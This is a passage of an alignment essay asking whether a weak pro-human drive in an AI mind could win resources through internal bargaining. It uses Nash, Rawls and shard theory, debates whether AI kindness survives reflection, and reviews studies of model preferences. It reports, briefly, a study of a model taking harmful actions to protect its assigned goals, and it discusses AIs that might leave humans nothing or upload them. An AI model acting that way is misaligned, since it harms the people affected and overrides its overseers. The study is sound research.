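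Gauthier also limited what counts as a fallback. Under his proviso, roughly, no one may improve their own starting position by making others worse off than they would have been in that person's absence. If we applied this to an AI and the people around it, the starting point would be a world where the AI had taken nothing from them. People already have the Earth, so a satiable care drive might be fully satisfied at that starting point. The proviso would protect what people already had, but it wouldn't entitle them to a share of distant stars.

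The choice of starting point also matters for AI systems that developers design to be fair. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that an AI should approximate the agreements that the people affected by its actions would reach. They describe a contract as leaving each person better off than their best outside option, and suggest using the Nash product to measure mutual benefit over a "non-cooperative baseline".

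Suppose two people can produce 1 together, and a third can add nothing. If the baseline is that the first two work without the third person, they gain nothing by including that person, who gets nothing. If the baseline is instead that nobody cooperates, and all three must agree, the Nash product is largest when each gets 1/3. The Nash formula can therefore exclude a powerless party or treat it as an equal, depending on the baseline. Levine and colleagues suggest weighting everybody's welfare equally as a reasonable default when negotiation would take too long, which would protect people with nothing to offer.

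An entitlement helps the care drive only if something in the mind enforces it against a main drive that would do better by ignoring it. Developers might train an AI to follow a decision procedure that none of its drives could rewrite. Several large drives might also uphold entitlements for the same reason they might uphold old bargains, but they could again make an exception for a permanently weak drive. A fixed procedure therefore seems more promising, though it would have to stay in place once the AI could modify itself.

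### If the drives agree before they know which is strong

Rawls's solution was to remove the knowledge that makes threats useful. In 1958 he imagined people choosing principles that would bind them in future circumstances they couldn't foresee. In *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1971) he went further and put the parties behind a *veil of ignorance*, where they choose principles without knowing their social position or natural abilities. He later wrote that a fair agreement must "eliminate the bargaining advantages" that build up in any society over time (quoted in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Otsuka, 2025).

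We can imagine the care drive and the main drive choosing a division before either knows which one it will be. The result depends on how they choose:

- Harsanyi would have them maximise their average utility, weighted by the chance of turning out to be each drive.
- Rawls declined to use probabilities and gave priority to the worst-off position.
- Scott Garrabrant, an AI researcher who worked at MIRI, defends using a geometric average in *Geometric Rationality*, a series of essays from 2022. This means raising each drive's utility to the power of its probability and multiplying the results, which gives the weighted Nash product with both fallbacks at zero.

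In the table, the chance of turning out to be the care drive is 1 percent under Harsanyi's and Garrabrant's methods, and each drive's utility runs from 0 to 1.

| Method | Linear care drive's share | Satiable care drive |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility (Harsanyi) | 0 | fully satisfied |
| Worst-off position (Rawls) | 0.5 | almost fully satisfied |
| Geometric average (Garrabrant) | 0.01 | fully satisfied |

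All three would protect a value that can be fully satisfied with few resources, and none of them depends on what the main drive could secure alone. For Garrabrant's method, this is true only if zero utility means getting nothing. If we set the main drive's zero point at what it could get by itself, the original problem returns.

But real drives may have full information about which of them is strong. Rawls's veil is a thought experiment about fairness, and a mind that wasn't already inclined to be fair would have no obvious reason to carry it out. According to the older encyclopedia entry, hypothetical agreements of this kind are a way of working out which principles are fair, and aren't meant to bind anyone as a promise would.

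Real uncertainty about which drive will end up controlling the mind could give the main drive a selfish reason to agree to share. Suppose that whichever drive wins would otherwise leave the other with nothing. They could agree that, whoever wins, a share k will go to humans and the remaining 1 − k to the main drive. If the main drive's chance of losing is q, it expects to gain q × (1 − k) from this deal and to give up (1 − q) × k. It comes out ahead whenever q is greater than k, so one chance in two billion of losing would be enough.

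The deal works so well because the care drive would give up nearly everything if it won in exchange for a tiny share if it lost. Two linear drives would have no such reason to make a deal, since each would value the gamble as much as the deal. Even a satiable drive like care would have nothing to offer if it would leave its unused resources to the main drive anyway.

The drives would also have to make the deal before they knew which of them would win, and keep it afterwards. An AI early in training may be uncertain which of its values will dominate, but it probably can't make deals between them yet. By the time it can, the winner may already be clear. An updateless mind might honour the deal it *would have* made earlier, but then we'd need to know how early a point it would reason from, and whether it would have given the care drive any real chance of winning.

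A sense of fairness learned from people might also help a value with no leverage get a share. Binmore (2007) argues that all the fairness norms we use in daily life share a structure that Rawls's original position captures in stylised form. If that is right, an AI trained on human writing and feedback might learn to reason as though it didn't know whose side it was on. It would also have to apply that reasoning to its own values and act on it. The model that quoted its charter for assigning ships' crews fairly still picked the cheaper crew, which shows that an AI can fail to act on such reasoning.

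Work on how fairness norms evolve is less encouraging for the powerless. In a model by Brian Skyrms, which the 2021 encyclopedia entry describes, pairs of agents each claim a third, a half or two thirds of a good, and both get nothing if their claims add up to more than the whole. Over time, most of the simulated populations settle on claiming half. But the greedy agents do badly because they get nothing when they meet an agent who claims half or more. If some agents could take the whole good whatever the others claimed, that pressure towards equal shares would disappear.

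## Is bargaining a sound model of how a mind settles its conflicts?

So far we have treated values as parties that can hold out for a better deal, and asked how much the weakest would get. But an AI's values might not be enough like agents to bargain, or the AI might decide on reflection which of them to keep. Even if the pro-human value won a share, the AI might use it in a way that did people no good.

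### Are the parts of a mind enough like agents?

Shard theory fits the idea of internal bargaining unusually well, but its own proponents doubt that shards are full agents. Alex Turner, who developed the theory with Pope, guessed that even the most advanced shards won't have private models of the world to consult in relative isolation. He didn't want readers to picture a mind full of little people, but he also said he didn't know enough about advanced shards to be confident.

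One reader replied with a hypothesis from the neuroscientists Michael Shadlen and Daphna Shohamy, who suggest that people make choices by retrieving memories about the value of each option. Someone choosing between an apple and a chocolate bar might recall how each tasted and how they felt afterwards. These memories sit in separate networks, which have to take turns reaching the neurons that add up the evidence. The reader concluded that each network is a small world model as well as a small value. For example, a memory of sweet juice predicts what licking the juice will do but has no information about when to say thank you. This would give the parts some private information, but a memory like this still couldn't plan ahead or carry out a threat.

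Pope's version of the theory makes it hard to count the parties. He describes a network with three layers, which we could call one agent or three agents that pass messages to each other, since training works the same way in both cases. If each reward changed only the layer responsible for it, one layer might come to value manipulating people, another solving maths problems and another helping people. Real training is much less tidy, so Pope expects a continuous distribution of overlapping values, in which shards are just the dense regions.

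Nash's rule can handle a continuous distribution, because we can replace the weighted sum of logarithms with an integral. It is harder to decide which values to group together. Suppose a mind has a linear care drive and a linear curiosity about people, each with a weight of 0.01. If they are separate components and all fallbacks are zero, each gets 0.01 of the resources. If they form one component that adds their utilities, with slightly more weight on curiosity, curiosity gets the whole 0.02. If we group the entire mind into one component, it maximises a single sum, and the linear care drive again gets nothing. The care drive's share therefore depends on boundaries that may not correspond to anything in the network. The satiable drive's share depends on these boundaries much less, because even maximising a single sum would satisfy it unless its weight in that sum is tiny.

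None of this rules out "as if" bargaining, which economists use to describe individual choices. For example, *Reason-based choice* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2012) models one person's choice as a bargain between two "inner selves" that rank the options by different criteria. The model contains no offers or threats.

On this reading, the results about how a given bargain divides resources still hold, including the satiable drive's advantage and the result that the weak value gets nothing when the main drive has nothing to gain from agreement. But the fallback becomes the zero point from which the mind measures each value's gains, rather than what happens when talks break down. We would have to infer that zero point from the mind's choices.

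Most of bargaining theory's results about strategy don't apply to drives within one mind, because no drive can walk out, hold back information or make threats. The mind as a whole could still refuse to trade away human lives. The care drive would lose most of its ways to improve its bargaining position, but the main drive could no longer extort concessions by threatening people.

### Would a reflective mind bargain with a value or judge it?

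Someone who notices a slight prejudice in themselves tries to get rid of it, rather than setting aside 1 percent of their decisions for it. Nash's rule doesn't allow for this, because it gives something to every component with a positive weight as long as there is a surplus to divide. An AI might see its slight concern for people as we see a prejudice, and remove it.

A defender of the bargaining model can reply that the removal results from a negotiation, as in shard theory's account of reflection. Pope describes somebody choosing a charity who finds that their everyday values give little guidance and considers adopting classical utilitarianism. A utilitarian shard would also affect decisions about stealing and killing, which older shards already govern. The older shards therefore search for cases where it strongly conflicts with them. They can then modify the new shard, restrict it to the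 new kind of decision, or reject it.

In Pope's example, established values screen a new one, but a dominant value might treat an old, weak one the same way. We could describe this as a bargain in which the main drive can delete the care drive, so without an agreement the main drive gets everything and the care drive gets nothing. However, we could describe any rejected value this way after the fact, so the description predicts something only if we know in advance which values can delete others.

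Bargaining might also be a temporary stage. Turner expects a wide range of shard-based minds to end up maximising a utility function. He imagines an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds, but daydreams about dogs while at work and so ends up with fewer of both. The dog shard and the diamond shard would both gain from a decision procedure that stopped them interfering with each other. They would reject a utility function if they foresaw that it would fill the universe with worthless imitations of dogs and diamonds. A critic pointed out that the shards might fail to foresee this, or that competition might force an AI to settle on a utility function before it was ready. A care drive could then lose everything through one mistaken merger.

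More hopefully, a mind might compromise because it thinks compromise is the right way to treat its own conflicting values. The care drive then wouldn't need leverage, and its share would depend on what the mind considered a good compromise.

We have some evidence about what people consider a good compromise. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked adults in the United States to imagine that their local health department was considering three proposals, and to choose the "best compromise". The proposals had different effects on three equally large groups, such as cheaper appointments, shorter waits or longer lives. In one scenario, one proposal would save the first group $1 a visit and the other two groups $101 each, while another would save every group $51. The unequal proposal has the higher total (203 against 153), but the equal one has the higher product (132,651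 against 10,201).

In each of four conditions, the researchers collected 216 answers to scenarios where the sum and the Nash product favoured different proposals. Participants who saw only the numbers chose the Nash option 116 times and the sum's option 37 times. In each of the three conditions with charts, they chose the Nash option between 145 and 165 times and the sum's option between 24 and 38 times. They preferred the Nash option even when the chart showed the totals as areas, which should have helped the sum's option. Participants also preferred the Nash option to the one that was best for the worst-off group, and to those favoured by sums with a penalty for inequality.

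GPT-4 favoured the Nash option even more strongly than people did. But when one proposal had both the highest sum and the highest Nash product, GPT-4 often chose a different one, so it probably wasn't following either rule consistently.

We can infer little from these results about how a mind would treat a weak value. The groups consisted of people, and we usually think people have a claim to fair treatment. It is much less obvious that a drive has such a claim, especially one the mind regards as a mistake. The groups were also the same size, whereas the care drive might have a weight of a millionth or less. And people were asked for a compromise, so the results don't show whether they would have chosen one unprompted. Moore and colleagues caution that although the same mathematics applies to conflicts within one person, the same assumptions may not.

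### Would the share help the people it was meant for?

Soares argued that an agent may decline to spend even a tiny fraction of its resources on something if it can spend them on something similar that it likes better. He said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that eventually led the fish to learn the meaning of friendship, which fits better with his other values. He expected people to treat a young alien civilisation similarly. An AI might also grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful people survived. It might have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences included letting the baby grow up.

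Christiano replied that ordinary kindness includes checking whether the recipients like the help, and trying something else if they hate it. He thought some utilitarians might "help" people in ways that most people consider as bad as murder, but that this was unusual. He added that an AI could avoid killing everyone without working out what humanity would want after ideal reflection.

Soares worried mainly about a more gradual change, in which people might approve of each step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, much as teenagers with great power might commit themselves permanently to a bad philosophy. But the exchange moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI would warp existing people instead of killing them.

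Nash's rule gives Soares's argument extra force, because an efficient bargain looks for the version of kindness that suits the main drive best. Suppose that leaving people in their bodies, with their sunlight, fully satisfies the care drive and takes 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the mind's resources. Uploading them takes almost nothing and satisfies the care drive slightly less. If both fallbacks are zero, whether the mind uploads people depends on how much worse the care drive considers uploading:

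| Care drive's weight | Loss of satisfaction needed to prevent uploading |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | one part in 22 million |
| a millionth | one part in 2,200 |
| a billionth | more than a third |

A care drive with a weight of 0.01 can secure almost exactly the outcome it aims for. With a weight of one billionth, it could still secure all the resources needed to keep people in their bodies, but the mind would upload them instead if that satisfied the drive three quarters as well. A weaker drive is therefore more likely to have its aim fulfilled in a distorted form, even when it could get enough resources to fulfill it exactly.

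Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that an AI's kindness towards existing beings would survive reflection. He expected the concept to break down, much as the wish for a continuous stream of consciousness becomes hard to apply once a mind can copy itself and edit its memories. He also compared such kindness to caring about the gods. People stopped doing things for the gods because they came to think that the concept didn't refer to anything real, not because they became harsher. An AI might similarly replace its concern for people with concern for an idealised humanlike mind that present humans barely resemble.

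Christiano took this partly as a prediction about what people would conclude if they thought for long enough. He didn't believe humanity would give up 99 percent of its kindness to existing beings, and he thought treating existing and merely possible beings impartially was typical of utilitarians but rare among others. Habryka answered that, after reflection, he expected to find it *kinder* to give no special consideration to whoever happened to be alive, so he wasn't proposing to trade kindness for something else.

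Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought it implausible that most people would, on reflection, let others who wanted to live die. He added that many agents will probably make trades or commitments before they finish reflecting, so a preference that wouldn't survive reflection could still have a lasting influence. This gives the care drive another reason to settle early, if the mind would keep the agreement after its concept of kindness changed.

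Christiano and Greenblatt seem more likely to be right about people than Habryka, since most people's concern for others is for particular individuals who exist. But this supports a prediction about an AI only if the AI's concern is of the same kind.

Another reply draws on Pope's continuous picture, in which looking for the one true version of a value is like looking for the one true sample from a bell curve. An AI's concern for people could then overlap with ours without matching it. Nash's rule might protect some of that overlap. If a mind held many versions of concern as separate components, and the versions that wanted people left alone had enough weight, the mind would satisfy those versions too. This protection would fail if other versions had incompatible plans for the same people.

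### What would show that a mind bargains?

A Nash bargain is surprisingly hard to distinguish from a single utility function, because the Nash product becomes a sum when we take logarithms. If the fallbacks never change and the options involve no lotteries, a mind that follows Nash's rule ranks everything on one fixed scale. Other tests can separate the models:

| Test | One weighted sum of values | One dominant value | Nash bargain |
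|---|---|---|---|
| Two values want an indivisible object, and a lottery is available | never strictly prefers the lottery | gives it to the dominant value | prefers a lottery |
| One value's fallback improves, but the options stay the same | no change | no change | that value gets more |
| Everything is worth twice as much to one value | that value may get more | no change | no change |

Evidence that an AI weighs its values against each other doesn't settle whether it bargains between them. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave the model Qwen2.5-32B 252 conflicts in which it could keep a goal only by doing some harm. A weighted combination of the goal's importance and the harm's severity explained 56 percent of the variation in conflicts left out of the fit. Letting the effect of the goal depend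 on the harm raised this only to 59 percent. The model seems to add the two factors on a single scale, which counts against one value always winning. But the result doesn't rule out a bargain, because Nash bargaining also maximizes a sum, that of the logarithms of each side's gains.

A preference for middle options would be more distinctive. In de Clippel and Eliaz's model, each self scores an option by how many others it beats, and the person picks the option whose lower score is highest. Suppose apartment A has better schools nearby and B is closer to work. Each wins on one criterion, so they tie. Now add C, which is closer to work than B but has worse schools. A scores 0 for location and 2 for schools, B scores 1 and 1, and C scores 2 and 0. The person now chooses B alone, because its lower score is 1 and the others' are 0. No single fixed ranking can produce this *compromise effect*.

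People also tend to switch to B if C is instead closer to work than A but worse than B on both criteria. Psychologists call this the *attraction effect*, and it is less informative than the compromise effect. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows that adding up an option's ranks can produce the attraction effect but not the compromise effect. In the apartment example with the compromise option, all three totals are 2, so adding gives B no advantage.

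GPT-4 showed strong signs of the compromise effect when choosing between job candidates, according to *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024). But it may have learned this from text by people, who show the effect too. Choosing the middle option can also be a sensible guess for someone who knows little about the choices. And Nash's own rule produces menu effects only if the available options determine the fallbacks, so a mind that shows no menu effects might still be bargaining.

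Current models' choices only partly fit a single ranking. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and found that more capable models had stronger preferences and were less often circular in them, as when a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a stricter test. They wrote weaker and stronger versions of 100 outcomes and compared each version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model with consistent values should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 passed in 41 percent of cases without reasoning and 59 percent with it, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better in both conditions.

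A model's task can also change its priorities. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between outcomes while writing things like news articles or Reddit posts. The task shifted the rates at which the models traded outcomes against each other, such as lives in different regions, by a median factor of 2.47. This counts against the view that each model has one fixed utility function. It is consistent with the idea that a model has shards that become active in different situations, but it doesn't show that the active shards bargain.

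A ranking can also predict a model's choices without influencing its other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), rankings fitted to seven models predicted 94.4 percent of new choices on average. The researchers then told the models that winning a writing competition would fund a particular outcome. Judges preferred the work done for highly ranked outcomes only 51.2 percent of the time, about chance, but preferred the work done when models were told to try hard 76.8 percent of the time. A Nash bargain fitted to a model's choices could similarly fail to predict the rest of its behaviour.

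Inconsistent choices don't show that a mind bargains either, because a theorist who can keep adding inner selves can explain almost any pattern of choices. In *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, Ambrus and Rozen (2015) show that even a complete theory of how the selves combine their preferences typically has no testable implications unless the number of selves is limited. In a 2012 version of the paper, they found that, for scale-invariant rules, five selves are generally enough to account for each "mistake". Christiano's picture of a mind with a trillion loosely related preferences would therefore be almost impossible to refute from choices alone.

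Researchers would need to identify a mind's components before studying how it resolves conflicts between them. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) creates the components artificially by giving a model two opposed personas with equal authority, such as a buyer and a seller. Across five models and eight pairs of personas, one persona dominated in 45 percent of responses. The models compromised in 30 percent, kept the two perspectives separate in 23 percent and refused in 2 percent. About a third of the compromises still leaned towards one side.

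These conflicts came from instructions, and the models' own values might interact differently. But the same design could test for bargaining if the researchers also varied what each persona would get when the model failed to reach a decision. If improving one persona's fallback, with the options unchanged, reliably moved the compromise towards that persona's preference, neither a fixed utility function nor a dominant persona would explain the shift.
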